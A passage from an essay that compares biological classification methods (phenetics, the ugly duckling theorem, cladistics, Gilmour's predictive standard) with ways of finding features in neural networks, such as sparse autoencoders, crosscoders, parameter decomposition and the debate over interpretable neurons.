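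Sokal and Sneath also had a statistical answer to the worry that the choice of characters was arbitrary. They treated the characters in a table as a sample from a much larger population of traits, ultimately contained in the genome. On this view, a classification should become more stable as taxonomists measure more characters, just as an opinion poll does when more people answer it.

### Regrouping the same animals

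The grouping in the small table depends heavily on the choice of characters. Suppose the taxonomist counts the heart, the eggshell and the care of young twice each. The crocodile and the bird now agree on 6 of 13 points, and the lizard and the crocodile on 5, so the crocodile joins the bird first.

Openly doubling those characters would break the rule of equal weighting, but recoding can have the same effect without breaking it. The taxonomist could replace "looks after eggs and young" with four characters: builds a nest, guards the eggs, responds to calls from inside the egg, and defends the hatchlings. The pheneticists excluded only logically redundant characters, and an animal could do any one of these things without the others. The totals are again 6 and 5 out of 13.

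The grouping also depends on the coefficient. Any two animals lack countless things, so some taxonomists ignore shared absences and use the Jaccard coefficient, a / (a + b + c). By this measure the lizard and the crocodile score 3/8, and the crocodile and the bird score 3/10. Suppose the taxonomist records "toothless beak" instead of "teeth". The information is the same, because the bird is the only one of the three with a beak and the only one without teeth. But the lizard and the crocodile now share an absence, which doesn't count, so their score falls to 2/7, just below the 3/10 for the crocodile and the bird.

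| Method | Lizard–crocodile | Crocodile–bird | Lizard–bird | Joined first | Cophenetic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | Lizard, crocodile | 0.94 |
| Heart, eggshell and young doubled | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.15 | Crocodile, bird | 0.69 |
| Jaccard, "teeth" | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.00 | Lizard, crocodile | 0.65 |
| Jaccard, "toothless beak" | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.00 | Crocodile, bird | 0.54 |
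| Heart, eggshell and young only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | Crocodile, bird | 1.00 |

The cophenetic correlation can't show which grouping is better, because it measures how well a tree summarises a set of distances, not whether the characters behind them were well chosen. The original method scores well, but a taxonomist who used only the heart, the eggshell and the care of young would get a perfect 1. Ancestry would place the crocodile with the bird, its closer relative, but the pheneticists had decided not to use ancestry.

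Ten characters are too few, and a larger sample would be more stable, but it could still be biased. A pollster has a list of voters to sample from, whereas Sokal and Sneath had no such list of traits. A taxonomist interested in parental care could keep adding characters of that kind, and the result would settle on the wrong answer as easily as on the right one. The taxonomist would also still have to choose a similarity coefficient, and Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An Information Measure for Classification*, noted that the similarity measures then in use led to significantly different results.

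### The ugly duckling theorem

The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that counting every possible character would make every pair of objects equally similar.

If we identify a predicate with the set of objects it is true of, then n distinct objects allow 2ⁿ possible predicates, because each object is either in the set or out of it. A predicate that is true of two particular objects must include both, but each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out, so there are 2ⁿ⁻² such predicates. By the same reasoning, 2ⁿ⁻² predicates are true of only the first object in the pair, and 2ⁿ⁻² are true of only the second. These counts are the same for every pair of objects.

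There are eight predicates for the lizard, the crocodile and the bird. One is true of nothing, three are true of a single animal, three are true of two animals, and one is true of all three. The lizard and the crocodile share two predicates, "is a lizard or a crocodile" and the one true of all three. Each of the other pairs also shares two. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, divides the number of shared predicates by the number true of at least one of the pair. This gives 2/6 for each pair of animals, and the ratio is one third for any two different objects in a finite collection. Watanabe named the theorem after Hans Christian Andersen's "The Ugly Duckling" because it implies that an ugly duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

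The theorem explains the result in the character table. Among these three animals, scales, teeth and four-legged walking are all true of the same pair, so the table contains one predicate three times. It also contains "crocodile or bird" three times and leaves out several other predicates. Adding more species would separate scales from teeth, but the table would then leave out many more predicates. According to 37steps, a website about pattern recognition, k yes-or-no characters can describe 2ᵏ different objects and can be combined into new characters in 2^(2ᵏ) ways. For ten characters that is 2¹⁰²⁴, a number with more than 300 digits.

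Blumson argues that it is hard to count only real properties, even though few people would accept "is a lizard or a bird" as one. A rule that excludes properties nothing has leaves every pair with a similarity of one third. A rule that allows only the most specific properties gives every pair a similarity of zero, since no two different objects share one. The philosopher David Armstrong accepted combinations such as "red and square" but rejected negative and either-or properties. Blumson argues that this view also implies that no two different things share any property. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight them by how natural or important they are. This again makes a raven more like a magpie than like a writing desk, but only because of the weights, which have to come from something other than a count of similarities.

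### Similar in what respect?

Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, rejects weighting properties by importance because importance changes with the situation. At an airport check-in, a spectator may group bags by shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passengers care about owner and destination. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquids and a third holds a red one. The colourless liquids look more alike, but one is water and the other is hydrochloric acid. The red liquid is water with a drop of vegetable dye, so a thirsty person would group it with the plain water.

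Goodman adds that the word "similar" becomes unnecessary once we specify the respect in which two things are alike. Saying that two glasses are similar in containing water means only that both contain water. In psychology, *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) cites an earlier argument that people weight a feature differently depending on the context and the task, so there is no single answer to how similar two objects are.

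A pheneticist can answer that a character table does specify the respects in which organisms are compared. Goodman's view allows for this answer. He accepts that if different laboratory methods produce closely matching maps of colours, for example, distance on the map is a reasonable standard measure. But he thinks such results "create rather than reflect a measure of sensory similarity". By that reasoning, a phenetic classification is a legitimate statement about the characters and coefficient it uses, but not a discovery about how similar the organisms are overall.

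Lewens (2012), in *Pheneticism reconsidered*, defends a modest version as one approach among several. He notes that microbiologists and botanists still use phenetic methods, and he argues that overall similarity is a defensible idea that even well-known critics such as the philosopher W. V. Quine implicitly rely on. I don't think Goodman's examples rule this out, because a pluralist can use different weights for different purposes. But the modest version doesn't let us determine which of two conflicting tables is correct, which was the purpose of the calculation.

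David Hull, a philosopher of biology whose 1970 comparison of the three schools became influential, objected to the idea of a classification free of theory. Someone has to decide which parts of two organisms correspond before a computer can compare them. The entry "walks on four legs" treats a bird's wings as the counterparts of a lizard's front legs, which is a judgement of homology. Sneath later acknowledged that his first book with Sokal had glossed over homology, and their second book, in 1973, discussed it in detail. Similarly, a caterpillar and a butterfly share few visible characters, but biologists put them in one species because they know that one turns into the other.

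Pheneticists can match the parts of different organisms without referring to ancestry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Owen defined a "homologue" in 1843, before Darwin published his theory, as the same organ in different animals. This answers the charge that phenetics implicitly depends on evolution, but Hull's objection remains because judging which organs are the same still relies on a theory of anatomy.

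### Reconstruction error as a measure of similarity

An SAE receives every entry of the activation, so researchers don't have to choose traits one by one or sample them without a list. They make choices about weighting through the loss instead.

For any set of perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … of length 1 that spans the space, the reconstruction error between an activation x and its copy x̂ splits into separate parts:

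‖x − x̂‖² = Σ (uⱼ · (x − x̂))²

If the SAE always fills in the average value for one direction, the average squared error from that direction equals its variance. Suppose one direction has a variance of 99 and another has a variance of 1. An SAE that reconstructs only the larger one explains 99% of the variance. But the smaller direction might record whether a sentence contains "not", and the model's answer might depend on it. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance and still recover few of the true features.

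The variance of the activations along a direction can change without changing the network's output. Suppose the next layer just multiplies the activations by its weights. If we make the activations ten times smaller along one direction and the corresponding weights ten times larger, the output stays the same. But the variance along that direction falls by a factor of 100, and so does the direction's influence on the SAE's loss.

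Pheneticists had this problem with units. Recording tail length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its contribution to a squared distance by a million, so they rescaled their measurements to make them comparable. SAE researchers could likewise rescale the activations so that every direction had the same variance. But this equal weighting is also a choice that affects the results, because directions that contain only noise would then count as much as directions the model relies on.

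### What each type of SAE can find

The encoder adds further restrictions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) study these in *Projecting Assumptions* by looking at each latent's receptive field, the set of activations on which the latent fires. A latent can stand for a single concept only if its receptive field covers that concept's activations and excludes the others. The encoder's design limits the shapes that receptive fields can take, and therefore the concepts that the SAE can isolate. The paper calls this a duality between SAE design and the geometry of concepts.

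In a standard ReLU SAE, a latent fires when w · x + b is above zero, which happens on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, but each latent still fires on only one side of a flat boundary. If three clusters of activations sit at the corners of a triangle and a fourth sits in the middle, any straight line with the middle cluster on one side also has at least one of the corner clusters on that side, so no single latent of this kind can fire on the middle cluster alone.

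A TopK SAE keeps only the k strongest latents, so whether one latent fires depends on the strength of the others. This gives latents more flexible receptive fields, which suit concepts that lie in different directions from the origin. But k is the same for every input, and some concepts may need more latents than others. Concepts in language models do seem to vary in this way. Some studies have found a single direction for truth, while the days of the week form a circle, which needs two dimensions, and refusal seems to involve several.

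Hindupur and colleagues built an SAE called SpaDE to show that a different design could find what these SAEs miss. Each of its latents has a prototype, a point in activation space, and responds according to the squared distance between the activation and that point. A function called sparsemax turns the distances into strengths. It negates each distance, adds the same amount to all of them and sets any negative results to zero, choosing the amount so that the strengths add up to 1. For squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 3, the amount is 0.8 and the strengths are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. If the middle distance were 1.5 instead, only the latent with the nearest prototype would be active, so the number of active latents can vary from one input to another.

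| SAE | Where a latent fires | Concepts that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Separable by a flat boundary; may differ in dimension |
| TopK | In a union of pyramid-shaped regions | Separable by angle; all of the same dimension |
| SpaDE | In a region that depends on distances to prototypes | Separable by distance; may differ in dimension |

The researchers first tested these predictions on artificial clusters in two dimensions, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a line could separate, but never exceeded 0.5 for one that no line could. TopK did moderately well on both. SpaDE reached 1 on both, although it also split one of the clusters in two.

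Another experiment used five clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions in a 128-dimensional space. TopK used the same number of latents for every cluster, and its error on a cluster fell below 20% of that cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. For the six-dimensional cluster, this took a k of 8. The other SAEs used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters, and their error stayed below 20% in nearly all cases.

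Hindupur and colleagues then trained a small language model on sentences from an artificial grammar with English word order, and its activations formed clusters by part of speech. SpaDE's best latents matched the parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored lower and did best at a different level of sparsity for each part of speech. On DINOv2's activations for photographs in ten classes, SpaDE's latents again matched the classes best. Four classes, including French horns and petrol pumps, had a latent with a perfect score.

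The tests on artificial clusters give the clearest evidence, because the researchers created the clusters and knew what an SAE should find. The tests on trained networks treat parts of speech and image classes as the correct answers, so they have the usual weakness of human labels.

All the experiments also used mutually exclusive concepts, as the researchers acknowledge. A word in their grammar has one part of speech, and a photograph belongs to one class. Such concepts suit SpaDE, but superposition was meant to explain cases where many features are present at once. SpaDE's training penalty also pulls active prototypes towards the data, so it could easily learn a prototype for "blue square" even if the model represents colour and shape separately, as an ordinary SAE can.

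Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no SAE design, including SpaDE, is likely to be best everywhere. They compare their argument with earlier results on disentanglement, the attempt to recover the separate factors behind a set of data. Those results showed that a method's built-in preferences have to match the structure of the data. Watanabe's theorem similarly implies that no grouping stands out until something favours certain predicates over others.

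They advise designing SAEs around what researchers already know about the geometry of a model's concepts, but that geometry is part of what researchers hope to learn from an SAE. Researchers can work back and forth, choosing a design that fits a known case, such as the circle of weekdays, and then using it to look for new concepts. This is close to Hennig's reciprocal illumination and carries the risk that Sokal and Sneath saw in that method. If researchers choose an SAE because it can represent circles, the circles it finds are weaker evidence that the model uses circles, so researchers need a test that doesn't depend on the same choice.

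## Grouping by common origin

Cladists decide which traits count by using ancestry, which Sokal and Sneath had chosen to leave out. A trait is evidence for a group only if the members inherited it from a common ancestor in which it was new. Biologists call this a shared derived trait. A shared ancestral trait, which goes back to an earlier ancestor, doesn't count, however obvious the resemblance.

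### Why the crocodile belongs with the bird

Biologists tell which traits are old by comparing the animals with an outgroup, a relative whose lineage branched off earlier. Salamanders can serve as the outgroup for the lizard, the crocodile and the bird. They have teeth and walk on four legs, so the lizard and the crocodile probably inherited both traits from a distant ancestor. The bird's ancestors also had them but later lost them. Salamanders have no scales, but fossils of early reptiles do, so scales also count as ancestral.

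Four other traits in the table belong to only one animal. Feathers can't show whether the bird is closer to the lizard or the crocodile, because neither has them. The remaining traits are the four-chambered heart, the hard eggshell and the care of eggs and young, which the crocodile and the bird share.

Counting the evolutionary changes that each possible tree requires gives the same result. If the crocodile and the bird are closest relatives, each of the three shared traits could have arisen once, in their common ancestor. On any other tree, each trait requires two changes, because it either arose twice or arose once and then disappeared in the lizard.

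| Characters | Crocodile with bird | Lizard with crocodile | Lizard with bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales, teeth, four legs | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Feathers, body heat, life in water, raised eyes and nostrils | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heart, eggshell, care of young | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Total changes | 10 | 13 | 13 |

Biologists call the preference for the tree with the fewest changes parsimony. Parsimony removes one of the problems with similarity coefficients. It no longer matters whether the trait is recorded as "teeth" or "toothless beak", because either way only the bird has changed.

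Other choices can still change the grouping. A taxonomist who knew about salamanders but not the early fossils would think that scales were new in the lizard and the crocodile. They would still group the crocodile with the bird, which takes 11 changes, rather than with the lizard, which takes 13. But if they also split "scales" into four characters, for the head, back, belly and tail, they would group the crocodile with the lizard, which would then take 16 changes rather than 17.

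### Mayr's reptiles

Any monophyletic group that contains lizards and crocodiles must also contain birds. The traditional reptile group excludes birds, so cladists reject it.

Mayr still kept reptiles as a group, which he regarded, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as a "grade", a group whose members share a well-integrated set of adaptations. A classification based only on branching order shows that birds and crocodiles are close relatives but not how different they have become.

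Cladists reply that no branch of the tree leads to the reptiles alone, so nothing in their history explains why they form a group. By contrast, all mammals, and no other animals, have mammary glands, hair and three bones in the middle ear, because one lineage acquired these traits and passed them on. The traits that reptiles share either arose in an ancestor of the birds as well or are absences, such as the lack of feathers. Mayr's approach also requires someone to judge how much change is enough to put birds in a separate group. He offered no unit for measuring that change, so the decision again relies on expert authority, which the pheneticists had complained about.

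I​n a neural network, too, the origin of a feature and its present role may suggest different groups.

### Testing whether a likeness is inherited

When we count changes, we assume that the crocodile's heart and the bird's heart are the same trait. In 1982, the palaeontologist Colin Patterson set out three tests for such claims.

- **Similarity.** The two parts should resemble each other in structure, position or development. A bird's wing and a lizard's front leg contain corresponding bones in the same order.
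- **Conjunction.** Two parts are not homologous if both occur in one animal. Patterson's example was an angel, which has arms as well as wings. If angels existed, their wings could not be modified arms.
- **Congruence.** The group that a trait marks out should fit the groups that other traits mark out. Two groups fit if one contains the other or if they have no members in common.

Powered flight fails the test of congruence because it would group bats with birds, whereas hair and mammary glands group bats with mice and elephants. Congruence is the most demanding of the tests because it uses evidence from the rest of the animal.

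It is also the test most open to Sokal and Sneath's charge of circularity, because the other traits are also only supposed homologies. Hennig's reciprocal illumination deals with this in rounds. Biologists build a tree from similarities that look inherited, re-examine the traits that don't fit, and build the tree again.

The best answer to the charge is that the procedure can still fail. Suppose three derived traits each occur in two of three animals, and chance decides which two. The probability that all three traits occur in the same pair is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9. For ten such traits it is about 1 in 20,000. Yet real traits do show a nested pattern that nobody built in. For example, no animal has both feathers and mammary glands.

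A good tree can also stay the same when some of its evidence is removed. Fossil eggs described in 2020 suggest that the first dinosaurs laid soft-shelled eggs, so crocodiles and birds may have evolved hard shells separately. Without the eggshell trait, grouping the crocodile with the bird still requires fewer changes than the alternative (9 rather than 11).

But the calculation assumes that the traits are independent. Building a nest and guarding it tend to evolve together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated traits. Some biases can also make many traits agree on the wrong tree. One is long-branch attraction, in which fast-changing lineages look more closely related than they are.

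### What "same origin" could mean in a network

Under one possible definition, two features have the same origin if tracing each of them back through training leads to the same earlier feature. Researchers can attempt this tracing with checkpoints, which are copies of the model that its developers saved during training.

Another definition uses the finished model. Two features have the same origin if the same part of its weights, or the same chain of earlier computations, produces them.

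Grouping features by shared history can give different results from grouping them by shared weights. A feature might split during training into two that depend on separate weights. Two features with separate histories might also come to rely on the same weights because sharing them is more efficient.

### Following features through training

*How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) used a separate SAE with 32,768 latents for each of six checkpoints of a Japanese-English model, from training step 10 to 988,240. One latent from the final checkpoint fired on text about the smell, colour or state of a substance. Separate SAEs can show what kinds of latent exist at each stage, but not which early latent, if any, turned into this one, because the numbering of latents is arbitrary in each SAE.

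Researchers could match latents that have similar directions or fire on similar texts. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) calls this error-prone, because even SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn partly different latents. A latent that seems to disappear between two checkpoints may still be in the model but missing from the later SAE.

A crosscoder avoids the matching by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints at once. Each latent has a single strength fᵢ for a given input but a different direction at each checkpoint t:

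x̂⁽ᵗ⁾ = c⁽ᵗ⁾ + Σ fᵢ dᵢ⁽ᵗ⁾

If a direction is close to zero at early checkpoints and long at later ones, the latent represents something that emerged during training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares these lengths. For two checkpoints, the relative length is

‖dᵢ⁽²⁾‖ / (‖dᵢ⁽¹⁾‖ + ‖dᵢ⁽²⁾‖)

A value near 0 means the latent belongs to the earlier checkpoint, near 1 to the later one, and 0.5 means both use it equally. If the latent's direction has length 0.2 in the earlier checkpoint and 0.6 in the later one, the value is 0.75. The paper also estimates how much the model's output would change if the latent's strength were zero. This matters because a long direction shows only that the latent helps rebuild the activations.

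The shared strength makes a crosscoder better at following features that persist than features that change. Suppose a feature first covers one kind of text and later covers a second kind too. A single latent can't represent this change, because the ratio between its strengths on the two kinds of text is the same at every checkpoint. The crosscoder would need another latent for the addition, so the growth of an old feature would look like a new feature. *Learning to Read Out* relaxes this constraint by letting each latent switch on or off for a given token at each checkpoint. It applies the method to the weights that turn the model's final activation into a score for each possible next token, so it tracks how the model's output vocabulary develops, not how features develop in general.

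Under Patterson's conjunction test, if an early feature is still present at the last checkpoint alongside a later feature that resembles it, the later one can't simply be the early one in a new form. It might have branched off from the early feature or arisen separately.

### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

Training changes a model's weights, and the weights and the input determine the activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives this as the reason to look for a model's mechanisms in its weights. Studying the weights would also avoid the problem of the curve in the data, which appears in the activations whether or not the model uses it.

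*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method that divides a model's weights into components, each as large as the whole model. The components must add up to the original weights, and only a few should be necessary for any one input. Since storing many model-sized components takes too much memory, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses smaller pieces and learns to estimate how much each one matters for a given input.

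The version that Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a complete language model is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

Wx ≈ Σ U_c (V_c · x)

A subcomponent reads how much of the direction V_c is in the activation x and writes the same amount of the direction U_c to the output. A leftover term holds whatever the sum of the subcomponents misses.

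Training looks for subcomponents that can be removed in any combination whenever they aren't needed. Combinations matter because errors can cancel. If one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so the method could wrongly class both as unnecessary. Removing only one would reveal the mistake. The 2025 version tests random combinations, including partial removals, while VPD searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

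This approach makes it harder to learn a false "blue square" category. Suppose an object's activation is the sum of a colour part and a shape part. The activations of a blue square and a red circle then have the same sum as those of a blue circle and a red square. A subcomponent's reading is a linear function of the activation, with no threshold, so if the reading is zero for the other three objects, it must be zero for the blue square too. An SAE latent can fire on blue squares alone because it has a threshold.

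The method could still go wrong in this toy case. If red is the exact opposite of blue, and circle the exact opposite of square, one subcomponent can handle blue squares and red circles while another handles red squares and blue circles. Each object then needs one subcomponent instead of two, so the preference for few subcomponents favours this pairing over separate subcomponents for colour and shape.

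Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into subcomponents. They report less feature splitting than in transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output instead of copying its input. The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as the transcoders' features. They also used the subcomponents to hand-edit the weights involved in predicting emotions, which is good evidence that they had identified something the model uses.

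In the attention layers, which move information between tokens, most subcomponents were spread over several attention heads, the units into which the designers had divided those layers. One detector for "it" followed by a verb such as "is" combined a subcomponent that reads the current token with another that reads earlier tokens. The same current-token subcomponent also paired with a different earlier-token subcomponent to do mostly the same job. Mayr might have grouped the two pairs together because of their role. Grouping by weights is less clear, since the pairs share only one subcomponent.

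If the components have all the required properties, Bushnaq and colleagues consider them strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms. They note in a footnote that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. The method assumes that a network uses some of its parts only on some inputs.

### The case for neurons

Neurons are the simplest candidates for a model's natural units because they exist before anyone trains a dictionary. The network also applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so we can't rotate neuron activations and preserve the output by adjusting the neighbouring weights, as we can in many other parts of the network.

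For example, ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). Applying ReLU in the rotated axes would therefore change what the network computes, so its neurons are not an arbitrary choice of axes.

The objection to neurons has been that they respond to unrelated things. In the best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers, including himself, had misread this evidence. He now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the interpretability company where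 several of VPD's creators also work.

Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. He improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, not the mixtures of unrelated things that would be expected if a shortage of neurons forced a network to combine them. For example, a small network might have one neuron for cars, while a larger one might have several for different kinds of car.

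Cammarata also re-examined the circuit through which many researchers first learned about superposition. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, but he found that no later neuron uses that combination to recover the car feature.

His preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B counted each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". About 90% of the poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. A *Titanic* neuron, for example, also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines.

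### Neurons that grow offshoots

Cammarata attributes much of the remaining variety to what he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

This is the closest analogue of homology found in networks. A pheneticist would find almost nothing in common between "iy" and "do it yourself". The intermediate "diy" explains why one neuron responds to both, much as fossils can connect two animals that no longer look alike. Neurons are also easier to trace than SAE latents, since each one keeps its place in the network throughout training.

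A common origin can also explain a mixture of concepts too easily, because an imaginative person can connect almost any two concepts in a few steps. The explanation becomes testable when it predicts an order. If "do it yourself" had appeared before "diy", the account would be wrong. Cammarata watched neurons during training, including the least interpretable ones he could find when he retrained the original InceptionV1 design, and reports that they came to respond to related things. A fair test would also ask people to connect the responses of randomly paired neurons. If they succeeded as often, finding a connection would be little evidence of a common origin.

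A shared history also doesn't show that the model still treats "iy" and "do it yourself" alike. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper that Goodfire published in November, comes closer to answering that question. It traces which earlier neurons make a given neuron fire and which later neurons use its output, then groups the neuron's firings into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons in the model studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had a single mode or one dominant mode. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The paper accepts that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

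Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of certain neuron activations to zero, which raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. In another test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from a written description, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage. Given only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, although this is an easy test for a neuron with a narrow subject. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so even a description as broad as "American states" would do well.

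A harder test compares neurons with random directions, which mix many neurons in arbitrary proportions. People can find a theme in almost any list of texts, so neurons need clearer themes than these mixtures to count as better units. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites work from 2013 in which neurons in image models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of modes, but their headline figures of 92.2%, 95% and 73% are not comparisons with random directions, so they can't establish that neurons are better units.

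### Further evidence and objections

Work from the Anthropic Fellows Program supports part of Goodfire's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fired on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of a Gospel. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron made the output "John" more likely.

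The same researchers found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. So even if each neuron has a clear role, a fact may not correspond to any single neuron.

The most detailed published criticism concerns the number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models must keep for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. Within each family of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them for each token.

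| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This weakens the idea that neurons make a model easy to read. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a list of 286,000 labels would not be a useful explanation of one token. It doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

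inneratom-ai also questions how far the 92.2% figure reflects the neurons themselves. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. It has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. One further expert processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When inneratom-ai included it and kept the error within the same limit, the model needed 12% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

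The router may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. If it sends only legal text to one expert, every neuron there will seem to respond to law. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's grouping of tokens with an ordinary clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from sorting the text. The critics haven't run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, so the result may not apply there.

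The choice of texts also matters because a neuron with one function in ordinary text might have another in unusual situations, and safety researchers mainly want to understand models in those situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts Goodfire's conclusions are based on and suggests trying nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post has no results of its own.

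*Media Monitor* also reports broader doubts. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, since someone could know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they work together. Cammarata says it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

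The case for neurons is also limited to the part of the model that contains them. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models use something like superposition in the residual stream, the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer, but not in their neurons. One of her reasons is that VPD found fewer active subcomponents than neurons in the neuron layers. If features outnumbered neurons, one would expect the reverse. The two ways of finding a model's parts therefore agree to some extent, though Linsefors also co-wrote the VPD paper. In attention, however, VPD's subcomponents didn't follow the divisions that the designers had built in.

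### Features without a family tree

Cladistics depends on animal lineages mostly splitting and rarely rejoining. True homologies therefore form nested groups, and a trait that groups animals in a way that conflicts with the other traits is suspect. Features inside a neural network have no similar branching history. The network's neurons start with separate random weights rather than descending from one original neuron, and each training step can change all of them at once. A new feature can also have more than one parent. For example, "blue square" could draw on both "blue" and "square".

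If features combine in this way, a lack of congruence doesn't show that a feature is false. "Blue" and "square" are both good categories in the earlier example, but they overlap without either containing the other. Under the cladists' rule, we would have to reject at least one of them.

Neural networks also have no obvious unit of descent comparable to the parents and offspring that biologists can point to in animals. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) explores "circuit Darwinism", the idea that circuits survive or disappear during training much as organisms do under natural selection. It concludes that this idea takes the hardest part for granted, because its predictions vary greatly depending on what counts as a circuit. One proposal is to look for parts of a network that training strengthens or removes together, which would define a common origin without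 requiring a family tree.

The comparison works better between models than within one. Developers often make several specialised models by finetuning, or further training, copies of one base model. The copies form a real branching tree, and each neuron in a copy has an identifiable ancestor in the base model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared neurons across this kind of split and found that finetuning reuses functions the neurons had acquired earlier. Even this tree's branches can rejoin, because developers sometimes average the weights of two finetuned models to make a third.

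## Predicting properties that were not used to form the groups

Biologists value family trees partly because they help predict traits that nobody has examined yet, since relatives tend to share them. In the late 1930s, the British botanist John Gilmour proposed judging every classification by such predictions, whatever method produced its groups. He called a classification natural if it serves many purposes, which it can do when the members of each group share many properties, and artificial if it serves only a few. The difference is a matter of degree. Because it doesn't depend on ancestry, researchers can apply the same standard to features in a neural network.

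The cabbage family is a good example of a group that predicts properties not used to form it. Botanists grouped cabbages, mustards and radishes by their flowers and fruits, and chemists later found that these plants also make mustard oils. Grouping plants by flower colour would help a florist but would be almost useless for predicting their chemistry.

### Counting correct guesses

In 1974 the statistician John Gower proposed a score for this kind of prediction. For each group and each character, we make the single guess that fits the most members, then count how many members it fits:

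W = Σ max(n₁, n₀)

Here n₁ is the number of members that have the character, n₀ is the number that lack it, and the sum runs over all groups and characters. Gower used the score to find the best grouping for a given set of characters. Gilmour's purpose requires characters that were not used to form the groups.

Suppose we group a bat, a dolphin, a mouse, an ostrich, a penguin and a sparrow by how they move. The dolphin and the penguin swim, the bat and the sparrow fly, and the mouse and the ostrich walk or run. We could also group them by the lower jaw, which has one bone on each side in the three mammals and several in the three birds. The table shows how many guesses about five other traits are correct under each grouping, with a single group of all six animals for comparison.

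| Held-out character | One group | By movement | By jaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds its young on milk | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Three bones in the middle ear | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Red blood cells without a nucleus | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Flippers | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Extra oxygen stored in the muscles for dives | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Total out of 30 | 17 | 21 | 26 |

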